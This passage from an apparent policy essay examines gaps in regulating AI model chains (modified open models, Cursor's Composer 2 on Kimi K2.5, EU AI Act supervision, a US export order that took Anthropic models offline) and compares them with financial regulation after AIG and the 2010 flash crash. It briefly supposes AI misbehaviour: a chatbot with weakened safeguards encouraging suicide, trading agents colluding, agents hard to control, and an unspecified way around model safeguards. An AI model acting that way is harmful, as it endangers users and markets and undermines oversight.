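Making sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, whichever program the offender uses, and prosecutors don't need to know which model it was derived from. The law should pursue offenders, who are usually the people most to blame. But the police have to find each one, usually after the harm, and prosecuting one user leaves the model available to the others. IEEE Spectrum cites an Internet Watch Foundation study of a single dark web forum, where users posted more than 11,000 AI-generated images in a month. The foundation judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal.

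Criminal law is also of little use when nobody meant any harm. Suppose the hobbyist only wanted a friendlier model and weakened its safeguards by accident. If the small company's chatbot then encouraged a distressed customer to commit suicide, there might be no crime to prosecute, though the customer's family might have a civil claim. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and can be liable for defects. That gives businesses a reason to be careful, but the directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would probably not apply to the hobbyist.

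The case for open release is stronger. Researchers could study Hugging Face's model families and build a tracing tool because the models were public. Modifications can also make models safer. When writers for IEEE Spectrum questioned Hugging Face about Stable Diffusion, the company recommended a version designed to suppress inappropriate images. Most changes are harmless, such as compressing a model to fit on a laptop, and imposing full provider duties for each one would overload the AI Office with paperwork and drive volunteers away. Hacker and Holweg also argue that it is usually cheaper for one developer to add safeguards at the source than for a thousand users to add them later.

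These are good reasons not to treat every modifier as a provider. They are much weaker reasons to ignore a person who deliberately removes safeguards and publishes the result, since that person knows what changed and could choose not to upload it. The economic argument also depends on the original developer doing the work. Release is the last point at which one company controls every copy of a model. But the start-up's model falls below the systemic-risk threshold, so the Act does not require the company to check at that point what a hobbyist could turn the model into.

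## Model chains that cross borders

A chain of modified models can run through several countries as well as several companies. In March 2026, for example, the San Francisco company Cursor released Composer 2, a model that writes software. Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by Moonshot AI in Beijing, and a third company, Fireworks AI, hosted it. The companies involved have confirmed the main facts. Each government can regulate only the part of such a chain within its jurisdiction.

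### From Beijing to Munich

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 in two stages. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset of mostly code. It then had the model attempt programming tasks and rewarded good solutions, while Fireworks ran copies of the model in the United States and Europe. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, so Cursor had changed the model a great deal.

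Cursor's launch material did not mention Kimi, and customers did not know that Composer 2 was built on it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor for an explanation, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. In a public reply quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks under an authorized commercial partnership.

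Suppose a software firm in Munich used Composer 2 from the day it came out.

| Link | AI rules where it is based | What the next link could learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, Beijing | Mainly rules for services offered to the public in China | A great deal from testing the weights, much less about the training data |
| Fireworks AI, United States | No general duty to examine the models it hosts | How the model performed on Fireworks' servers |
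| Cursor, San Francisco | California's frontier law, which probably does not apply | At launch, not even which model Cursor had started from |
| Software firm, Munich | The EU AI Act, with few duties for users of an ordinary coding tool | Whatever the firm tells its own customers |

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They apply to a chatbot that Moonshot offers there but give little protection to a programmer in Munich who uses an American product.

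Composer 2 would cross California's threshold if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, so the total is about four times what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. For Composer 2 to cross the threshold, Kimi K2.5 alone would have needed about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the rule applied to the start-up's model, it would have needed about 130 trillion training tokens, which is implausibly many.

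The result is different in Europe. Unlike the hobbyist, Cursor probably became the provider of a new model when it first offered Composer 2 to customers there. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, and Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original training. Cursor may also have owed the heavier duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Composer 2 would exceed that if Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on more than about 13 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model. Cursor would have to get the real number from Moonshot or estimate it.

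The Munich firm would have learned little from any of this. Because it only uses the model, it would not have received the technical documentation. It could have read the public summary of the training data, but that does not cover how safely the model behaves.

### Which European authority supervises the product

How much training Cursor did may also determine who regulates it, because the European Commission's *Article 75* text gives the AI Office sole authority where one provider made both the model and the system. If Cursor counts as the developer of a new model, the AI Office supervises both the model and the coding tool. If Cursor had barely altered Kimi, a national authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise Moonshot's model, even though the tool might look the same to the customer.

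The rule also covers separate companies in one group. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and it also owns the AI developer xAI. If Cursor moved its tool to an xAI model, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, because they would come from the same group.

National authorities keep four kinds of system even when one company made everything:

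- AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity networks
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

The AI Office's exclusive remit covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. The Munich firm is only a customer, so a German authority would supervise it in every version of the scenario.

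There is a good case for this arrangement. The European Union had already given the Commission exclusive control over general-purpose models before the Digital Omnibus, and a company that makes both the model and the system can now deal with one supervisor that sees how they fit together. Problems arise when the two have different supervisors and nobody knows whether the model or the system failed.

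### A hiring tool that penalizes parental leave

Suppose an American developer supplies a general-purpose model to a Spanish software company, which uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. A Spanish retailer buys the tool. After a year, it turns out that people who took parental leave almost never reach an interview.

The model may have learned to treat gaps in employment as a weakness. The software company may have instructed it to reward continuous experience. Or the retailer may have rejected everyone outside the top 20 without reading their applications. An investigator could distinguish the first two causes by submitting applications that differ only in the dates of leave, first to the model alone and then to the finished tool.

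All three may well have contributed. Suppose the model scores an applicant two points lower out of 100 for a year's leave. If 200 people apply and most of the good ones score within two points of one another, this seemingly small error keeps nearly everyone who took leave off a shortlist of 20. The developer can fairly call the bias slight, the software company can say that its tool only sorts the scores, and the retailer can say it trusted a product it had paid for.

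Who can get the evidence depends on who built the tool.

| Evidence | Spanish company built the tool | American developer built the tool itself |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer trained and tested the model | AI Office | AI Office |
| The tool's instructions, tests and records | Spanish authority | AI Office |
| How the retailer used the rankings | Spanish authority | Spanish authority |

In the first version, the Spanish authority has two of the three parts and can ask the American developer for the third. If it has made "all appropriate efforts" and still cannot finish its investigation, Article 75(3) lets it send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, the information that the Office considers relevant.

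This duty to share evidence has a deadline, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Hiring tools are on the high-risk list, but the rules for that list do not take effect until 2 December 2027, so the Spanish authority could probably make little use of the procedure before then. A coding assistant like Composer 2 would not normally qualify as high-risk. The AI Office also decides what is relevant, which is a problem if the Spanish authority does not yet know what it is looking for.

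The software company can also complain to the European Commission about the model's provider. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has been open since 31 July 2026 to companies that build on a model. The complaint must give reasons and cannot be anonymous. A small company might hesitate to accuse the supplier its product depends on. The rejected applicants cannot use the channel because they are not downstream providers.

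In the second version, the AI Office has the two hardest parts, and national authorities must cooperate actively with it and help with inspections. If the developer reports a serious incident, the Office must in turn promptly pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the developer or its legal representative is located. If the representative is in Ireland, the information goes to the Irish authority, even though the applicants and the retailer are in Spain. The Irish authority could forward it, and the AI Office would probably consult the Spanish authority during an investigation, but Article 75 does not guarantee that the Spanish authority will be informed first or quickly.

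### When a model's maker excludes Europe

A developer that avoids selling its model in Europe may still count as the model's provider there under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines. Suppose a Canadian developer supplies a model to a Swiss company, which builds it into a hiring tool and sells the tool in Austria. The sale counts as placing the model on the EU market, and the Canadian developer is normally the model's provider even though it never dealt with anyone in the EU.

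The exception is when the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. The Swiss company then counts as the provider of both the model and the tool.

An advantage of this rule is that every general-purpose model in a product sold in the EU has a provider with legal duties. Without it, a developer could disclaim responsibility in one line of a license while its model spread through Europe in other companies' products. The Swiss company also chose to sell in Austria and could have picked a different model.

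But the rule gives the duty to the company with less information. The Swiss company would have to document how someone else trained the model and summarize data it has never seen. If the model posed systemic risk, the company would also have to evaluate it and reduce the risks, possibly with a handful of staff. In practice, the rule may work as a ban on using such models in Europe, but only if somebody notices the sale. Otherwise, the Austrian customers depend on a provider that cannot meet its legal duties.

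### Anthropic's models go offline

In June 2026, companies that had built on American models learned that a government could suddenly cut off their access. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any foreign person's access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

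The government worried about a reported way around the models' safeguards, which might have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and also present in other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and by 1 July the company had restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

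The Commerce Department often sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters, but using one here was much more unusual. The department had held in three published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. No other agencies reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

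Suppose a Danish company had built its customer service on Fable 5. On 12 June the service would have stopped working. The company could have switched to another model, but its instructions and tests would have been written for Fable, and the replacement might have failed in ways nobody had tested for. Anthropic could not have promised by contract to ignore the order. The Danish government had no say in it, and the AI Act would not have helped much, because the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model but cannot make a foreign company keep supplying one.

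Politicians abroad reacted with alarm. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes the shutdown as the first effective use of what some called an American "kill switch". The European Commission warned that such controls should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) treats the order as a significant step toward normalizing such cut-offs. In the known legal challenge, a customer with employees in Canada asked a US court to cancel the order.

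One risk was that foreign attackers would misuse the models. The Commerce Department came close to owning that risk, since it had a security mandate, a warning from an American company and, as it turned out, enough power to take the models offline worldwide. The other risk was that suddenly withdrawing the models would harm people who relied on them. Anthropic knew who its customers were but could not lawfully keep serving them all. The department could have given notice or exempted safe uses from the start, but it had no evident duty to protect a Danish company's customers.

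A company running its own copy of Kimi K2.5 would have noticed nothing. Having their own copies protects users of open-weight models from a foreign government's order, but it also makes an altered model hard to recall. A single authority able to switch off a dangerous model everywhere would probably sometimes use that power against other countries' wishes.

### Passing on a warning

If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weakness, other governments and developers had good reason to want the details. But the Commerce Department did not publish its letter, and no treaty in force required it to warn anyone.

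Countries already have such a duty for some dangers. Under World Health Organization rules, for example, they must report even a single case of smallpox. No comparable duty exists for AI. The Council of Europe's convention is not yet in force. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess AI research and a regular dialogue for governments to discuss AI policy, but neither was set up to receive urgent reports. Several governments' AI institutes formed an international network in November 2024, mainly to work together on testing methods. Its members can warn one another if they wish, but China, where Moonshot trained Kimi, was not a founding member.

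Before countries can share warnings about AI incidents, they need to agree on which incidents warrant them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria, applied in order. An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether an exclusion applies, for example for military uses. Three kinds of event are escalated immediately, even if nobody has been harmed: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and the developer losing control of the model. For everything else, the assessor checks whether earlier incidents had the same cause, how severe the combined harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss. The incident is then escalated for international coordination, shared with other countries as an alert, or discarded.

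Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. One alert was for an exposed database on a platform for agents, much like Moltbook's. Combining related incidents was especially useful. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual images an hour. Each image alone scored only moderately, but the case met the criteria once the assessors treated the images as a single incident. The evidence is modest because the same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and applied the test.

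The criteria would improve on current law in several of the cases here. The Hugging Face breach would immediately qualify as a loss of the developer's control, and no one would have to prove deception or wait for an injury. The hiring tool probably would not be severe enough to escalate. But if tools built on the same model were rejecting parents in six countries, an assessor could group the cases and send an alert, and the Spanish authority would then know to look at the model.

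But somebody would first have to notice that the six cases had a common cause. Gomez and colleagues stress that a trigger is useless if it depends on data nobody holds. A Spanish authority that does not know which model is inside a hiring tool cannot connect the tool with a complaint in Poland. Cursor's silence about Kimi was harmless as far as anyone knows, but that kind of omission would keep two authorities from realizing they had the same problem.

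### Do contracts and European law already bind the chain?

One could object that contracts already link the companies in a commercial chain. Moonshot can set terms for Fireworks, Fireworks for Cursor, and Cursor for its customers. Customers who want to know which model is inside a product can demand a clause that names it. European law also puts pressure on these companies. Gupta (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act for the Downstream Provider* that the Act covers companies with no presence in Europe if people there use their system's output.

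This is a serious reply, and recent changes strengthen it. The Act requires written agreements on information for components of high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus added fines for failing to make them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, detailed rules have set out since 10 August 2026 how the Commission can get technical access to a foreign company's model and appoint independent experts to examine it. A company like Cursor, with paying customers in Europe, has strong reasons to cooperate.

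Contracts are still a poor way to move safety information along a chain. Each one binds only the companies that sign it, so the Munich firm has no claim on Moonshot and may not know that Moonshot exists. The parties can also agree to keep that information confidential. People outside the chain, such as the rejected applicants in Spain, did not negotiate any of the terms.

The AI Act's reach is also uneven. When the AI Office investigates an AI system, it can enter and search business premises only in the Union. Elsewhere it has to rely on requests, fines and the threat of closing the European market. That threat matters a lot to a company that sells subscriptions in Europe, but much less to a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money at home, because Europeans could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

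For Composer 2's European customers, the risk nearly has an owner. If Cursor is the provider, the AI Office has a duty to supervise both the model and the tool, can demand information about them and can order Cursor to fix or withdraw them. It would mainly lack information that only Moonshot has. Customers elsewhere have less protection. Of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues compared, only the EU requires developers to evaluate their models, so an authority in one of the others might have to wait for the EU to find a fault in Composer 2 and then rely on the EU to share the warning.

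## Gaps in financial regulation

Financial regulators faced gaps like these long before AI regulators did, and legislators have since closed some of them. The best-known case is the insurer AIG, which the US government rescued in September 2008 after the company ran out of cash. Much of AIG's trouble came from contracts that several regulators had left unregulated, each for a different reason.

### How AIG ran out of cash

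American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers, with about $1 trillion in assets. One of its smaller subsidiaries, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, many of them from London.

In a credit default swap, one side pays a regular fee and the other promises to cover the loss if a borrower defaults. Suppose a bank owns $100 million of mortgage bonds and pays AIG $100,000 a year for protection. If the bonds default and the bank loses half its money, AIG owes it $50 million. This looks much like insurance, but an insurer has to hold reserves against future claims, and AIG Financial Products did not have to. Also unlike with insurance, the buyer of a swap doesn't need to own the bonds.

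AIG got into trouble before most of the bonds had defaulted. Many of its contracts required it to hand over collateral if the bonds' market price fell or if a rating agency downgraded AIG. If the bonds in the example fell to $90 million, the bank could demand up to $10 million at once, equal to a hundred years of fees. AIG could therefore have run out of cash even if it was right that homeowners would keep paying.

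By 2007, the unit had sold protection on more than $500 billion of debt. About $80 billion of this was on bundles of mortgage securities, many of them backed by loans to risky borrowers. Goldman Sachs asked for $1.8 billion in collateral in July 2007, and other banks followed. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, rating agencies downgraded AIG, which set off demands for collateral that AIG could not meet. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of nearly 80%.

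The rescue grew to about $180 billion, according to Life Insurance International. Part of the money went to closing out the mortgage swaps, and the banks on the other side got paid in full. The government sold its last shares in December 2012 and reported an overall profit of $22.7 billion, but taxpayers had carried an enormous risk that AIG had never paid them to take.

### Three regulators and one exempt product

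State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, but AIG Financial Products was not one of them. In 2000, New York's insurance department decided that a swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss. Federal deregulation then barred states from regulating AIG's swaps, even though they resembled insurance contracts, according to Insurance Journal's (2011) account of the official inquiry.

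That deregulation was the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. It exempted most privately negotiated derivatives, including credit default swaps, from regulation by the two federal agencies that might have set rules for them: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Neither agency could make AIG set money aside when it sold a swap.

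This left the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks, or thrifts. It became the supervisor of the whole AIG group in 2000 because AIG owned a thrift. The thrift had $1.1 billion in assets, according to testimony by OTS (2010), or roughly a thousandth of the group's total. European supervisors had accepted the OTS as AIG's group supervisor, so they had less reason to examine the London business themselves.

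In August 2008, an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York listed six concerns about AIG, including the collateral it had already posted, the further collateral it would owe after a downgrade, and its limited access to emergency credit. The list, which appears in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes fairly accurately how AIG failed a month later. But the New York Fed did not supervise AIG. John Reich, who ran the agency that did, told the commission that even in September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's swap liability was.

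### Missing powers or poor supervision

The FCIC, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, blamed AIG's own risk management, the deregulation of derivatives and the OTS. It concluded that the OTS had authority over the entire AIG group but lacked the capability to supervise a company of that size. It also found that the OTS did not understand that its responsibility included AIG Financial Products.

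*Thrift regulator hits back at AIG criticisms* reports that the OTS defended itself by saying its oversight of the unit was limited because credit derivatives were unregulated. The OTS also pointed out that the unit had been in business long before the agency arrived. But its acting director, Scott Polakoff, had told the Senate in March 2009 that the OTS should have directed AIG to stop selling these swaps before December 2005, which suggests that it had the power to do so.

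Critics of the missing-powers explanation argue that AIG needed better risk management, and that another regulator would not have supplied it. Their best evidence comes from another part of the business, AIG's life insurers, which lent out their bonds, invested the cash in mortgage securities, and lost about $21 billion on them in 2008. State regulators clearly had authority over the insurers, but that did not prevent the losses. Peter Wallison, one of the commission's dissenting members, said it had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives were a significant cause of the crisis (quoted in PropertyCasualty360, 2011).

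The critics are right that the risk from AIG's swaps almost had an owner. The OTS had the duty and probably the power to act, and it could have asked for the information. In that respect, the AIG case resembles the Hugging Face breach, where one organization could have stopped the danger but failed to put together what it knew.

But the exemption still mattered. If a rule had required AIG to put up money with every swap, the unit would have had to find more cash as it grew, whether or not anyone at the OTS understood the product. Without such a rule, oversight depended on the judgment of an agency whose main expertise was in savings banks. The exemption also helps explain why AIG could lawfully sell so much protection. Prosecutors investigated Joseph Cassano, the head of the unit, but never charged him.

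Congress addressed both problems in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The act abolished the OTS and transferred its supervision of companies that own thrifts to the Federal Reserve. It also divided oversight of swaps between the SEC and the CFTC and required firms to report their trades. Many standard contracts now had to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. States still cannot regulate swaps as insurance, because the act says that swaps are not insurance.

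### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* describes how the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and then recovered most of the loss. At its lowest, the index was about 9% below the previous day's close. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for almost $100,000.

The SEC and the CFTC published preliminary findings twelve days later and a joint report on 1 October (Schapiro and Gensler's *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, 2010). The report's account starts with an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time (WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

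The program's weakness was that it used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it sold 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. If this raised the volume to 50,000 contracts a minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

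The futures exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. But the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too abruptly. This was sensible for each firm, but so many paused at once that buyers disappeared. Some of the remaining offers to buy were placeholders priced as low as a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

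All of this could have happened without anyone breaking a rule. As with the two shops' pricing agents, testing the selling program alone would probably not have revealed the danger.

People still disagree about how much the large order mattered. The exchange operator CME immediately objected that the order made up less than 9% of volume while it was being filled, and that more than half of it was filled as prices were rising. Economists including Andrei Kirilenko, a former CFTC chief economist, later found that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse.

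In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with trying to push prices down by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. He had used this method on the day of the crash but turned his program off minutes before the steepest fall, so he may have weakened the market without setting off the collapse. Two federal agencies had spent almost five months on their joint report, which did not mention him.

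### A quick remedy and a slow one

The SEC approved the first new trading halts five weeks after the crash. If a large company's share price moved 10% within five minutes, exchanges had to stop trading the shares for five minutes. Since 2013, a more refined system has also blocked trades outside a moving price band. A rule for halting the entire market already existed, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow, and the Dow fell by less than that during the crash. Regulators lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, and the revised rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

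Halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders who could not see prices for many of a fund's holdings struggled to value the fund, which probably made some falls worse. Even so, the shares did not trade for a penny that day, and regulators could adjust the rule afterward.

The shared record of orders took far longer. In 2010, investigators had to assemble data that exchanges and brokers kept in different formats. The SEC proposed a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail, in May of that year.

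| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes the record |
| July 2012 | The SEC orders exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator to plan it |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves their plan |
| Early 2019 | The exchanges replace the first contractor after missed deadlines |
| June 2020 | Brokers begin reporting their orders |
| 2024 | The last main part, on customers, comes into operation |

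The first broker reports took ten years to arrive, and the database took about fourteen to complete. Every firm had to change its systems, and the exchanges and brokers fought over the cost. Privacy was a serious objection too, since the database would hold details on millions of investors. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names and addresses of individual American customers.

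The SEC's consolidated audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, which the CFTC oversees. Even when complete, it would not show the E-mini futures orders that begin the two agencies' joint report on the 2010 flash crash. The agencies can exchange data, as they did in 2010, but someone would still have to combine it.

### Two bodies for the whole system

After the crisis, the United States and the United Kingdom each created a body to look for risks that supervisors of individual firms might miss.

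From 1997, three British institutions shared responsibility for financial stability. The Bank of England monitored the financial system as a whole, the Financial Services Authority supervised individual firms, and the Treasury was responsible for legislation and public money. When the bank Northern Rock ran short of cash in 2007, the Authority had the knowledge of the firm, the Bank could lend to it, and the Treasury had to approve a rescue. Savers were queuing outside its branches before the three institutions had shown that they had the situation under control. The government that took office in 2010 concluded that no single institution had the responsibility, authority and powers to deal with threats to the whole system.

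The UK's response was the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), part of the Bank of England. The legislation establishing it took effect on 1 April 2013, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). The American counterpart is the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Dodd-Frank Act created in 2010.

| | FSOC | FPC |
|---|---|---|
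| Who sits on it | The Treasury secretary and the heads of the main federal financial regulators, among others | Bank of England officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and outside experts |
| Strongest powers | Putting a financial company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision | Ordering regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on mortgage lending |
| Power over other risks | Recommendations to regulators and Congress | Recommendations, including on which activities the Treasury should bring under regulation |

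In July 2013 FSOC used its strongest power, designation, on AIG, which put the company under Federal Reserve supervision and required it to prepare for stricter rules. The council removed the designation in September 2017 by six votes to three. The removal was partly a sign of success, because AIG by then had roughly half its pre-crisis assets and had wound down most of the swaps business.

But the council has not designated a company in over a decade, American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports. MetLife persuaded a court to cancel its designation in 2016, and the council released Prudential, the last company still designated, in 2018. In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose guidance that would mostly restore its 2019 approach (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The council would look first at risky activities and turn to individual companies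 only if that was not enough.

A reasonable argument for this order is that if FSOC designates one seller of a dangerous product, customers can buy it from another, while a rule for the activity covers every seller. But FSOC can only recommend such a rule, and only a regulator with power over the activity can adopt it. No regulator had that power over credit default swaps in 2007. FSOC would have had to ask Congress for a new law, and AIG might well have failed before Congress passed one.

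FSOC was still meeting in September 2026, when it heard from Treasury staff on markets, banks and household fraud and approved a $9.3 million budget for the next fiscal year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

The FPC has been more active, but it failed to prevent a crisis among pension funds. In 2018 it had already examined how some of these funds used borrowing to increase their exposure to government bonds. When bond prices fell sharply in September 2022, the funds faced collateral calls like those that had drained AIG, and they sold bonds to meet them, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral.

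A different regulator supervised the pension schemes, and many of the investment funds they used were based in Ireland and Luxembourg. The committee's responsibility for the entire system had made it more likely that somebody saw the risk, but the committee could only recommend changes and couldn't order the funds to hold more cash. In 2023 it recommended that the Pensions Regulator set minimum standards for the funds' resilience and be given a remit to consider financial stability.

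### AI agents in markets

The Bank of England has become more worried about AI since 2025. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he warned that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and drive away the firms that others rely on to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

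This concern is mostly about the future. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of 196 firms, of which 105 answered detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% used agents in some form, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that at most 9% expected to have agents executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year. The survey is a decent guide to established firms but provides little information about agents that customers run for themselves.

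Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that people could not realistically approve everything an agent does (Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). The Bank is exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

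A switch that cuts off one faulty agent is clearly useful, and European rules have required trading firms to have one for their algorithms since 2018. Cutting off many agents at once is much riskier because they might include most of the buyers. In 2010, some shares had no serious bids partly because trading firms paused at the same time.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* asks whether regulators could see and contain the collective behavior of financial firms' AI models, even if each firm governed its own model well. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are running Project Logos, a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The usefulness of the results will depend on whether the simulated agents resemble the ones that firms eventually use, which firms may not want to share.

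In the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) cited recent incidents as further evidence that both single agents and groups of agents are hard to control. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) explains that agents could also speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each one works as intended.

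Suppose a million people tell their AI agents to keep their savings somewhere safe. A rumor about one bank spreads, and within a few minutes every agent moves its owner's money, causing a bank run even though each agent followed its instructions. Fast bank runs already happen without agents. In March 2023, human customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. But agents might leave the authorities minutes to respond instead of hours, and neither the bank nor the Bank of England could easily tell which withdrawals came from agents or which model those agents used.

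Financial authorities have gained some power over suppliers. Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a technology company whose failure would threaten the financial system, and financial regulators can then set rules for its services to the sector. Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained in April 2026 that these powers were "sitting unused". The government said it expected to make its first designations by the end of the year (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). FSOC's designation power applies only to companies that are mainly financial, so it would not cover an AI developer even if most trading firms used its models.

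The FCA's *The Mills Review* expects risks to shift from harm within one firm toward harm across the system as firms and consumers delegate more to AI, but it also warns against rushing to write rules. That seems reasonable while so few agents can trade. But there is a case for starting early on a shared audit trail of agents' actions, because it could easily take longer to build than the agents take to spread.

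### Why finance was easier to repair

Regulators' biggest advantage after the flash crash was that thousands of firms traded through a few exchanges. A halt there stopped every program at once, regardless of its owner or purpose. Moltbook could have closed its site, but its agents would have kept running on their owners' computers and could have interacted elsewhere.

Regulators could also define an emergency as a 10% price move in five minutes, and an exchange could check for it automatically. It is hard to think of an equivalent measure for the agents on the German wiki. The number of posts might have worked, but a few posts containing a stolen password would do more harm than thousands of copied answers.

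Brokers and exchanges had to register to do business, and the law already required them to keep records, so the investigators in 2010 knew whom to ask for data, although assembling it was difficult. People tracing AI agents across the web often have a made-up name and an internet address to work from.

Financial damage is also unusually easy to reverse. Exchanges cancelled the strangest trades of 6 May within a day or so. When cash runs out in a panic, a central bank can create more. By contrast, no public body can recall every copy of an altered model or make Hugging Face's private data secret again.

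The cost of the financial crisis also put political pressure on Congress, which passed the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after AIG's rescue. No AI incident has come close to the scale of that crisis, so legislators have had less reason to override the companies and agencies that prefer the existing arrangement.

Agents that handle money are a partial exception, because they have to use the financial system. A bank can still refuse a payment from a hobbyist's agent running on an altered open-weight model. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions already restrict third parties' automated access to customers' accounts. To restrict access selectively, they would need to know which agent started a transaction, whom it was acting for and what that person had allowed it to do.

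## Gaps in environmental regulation

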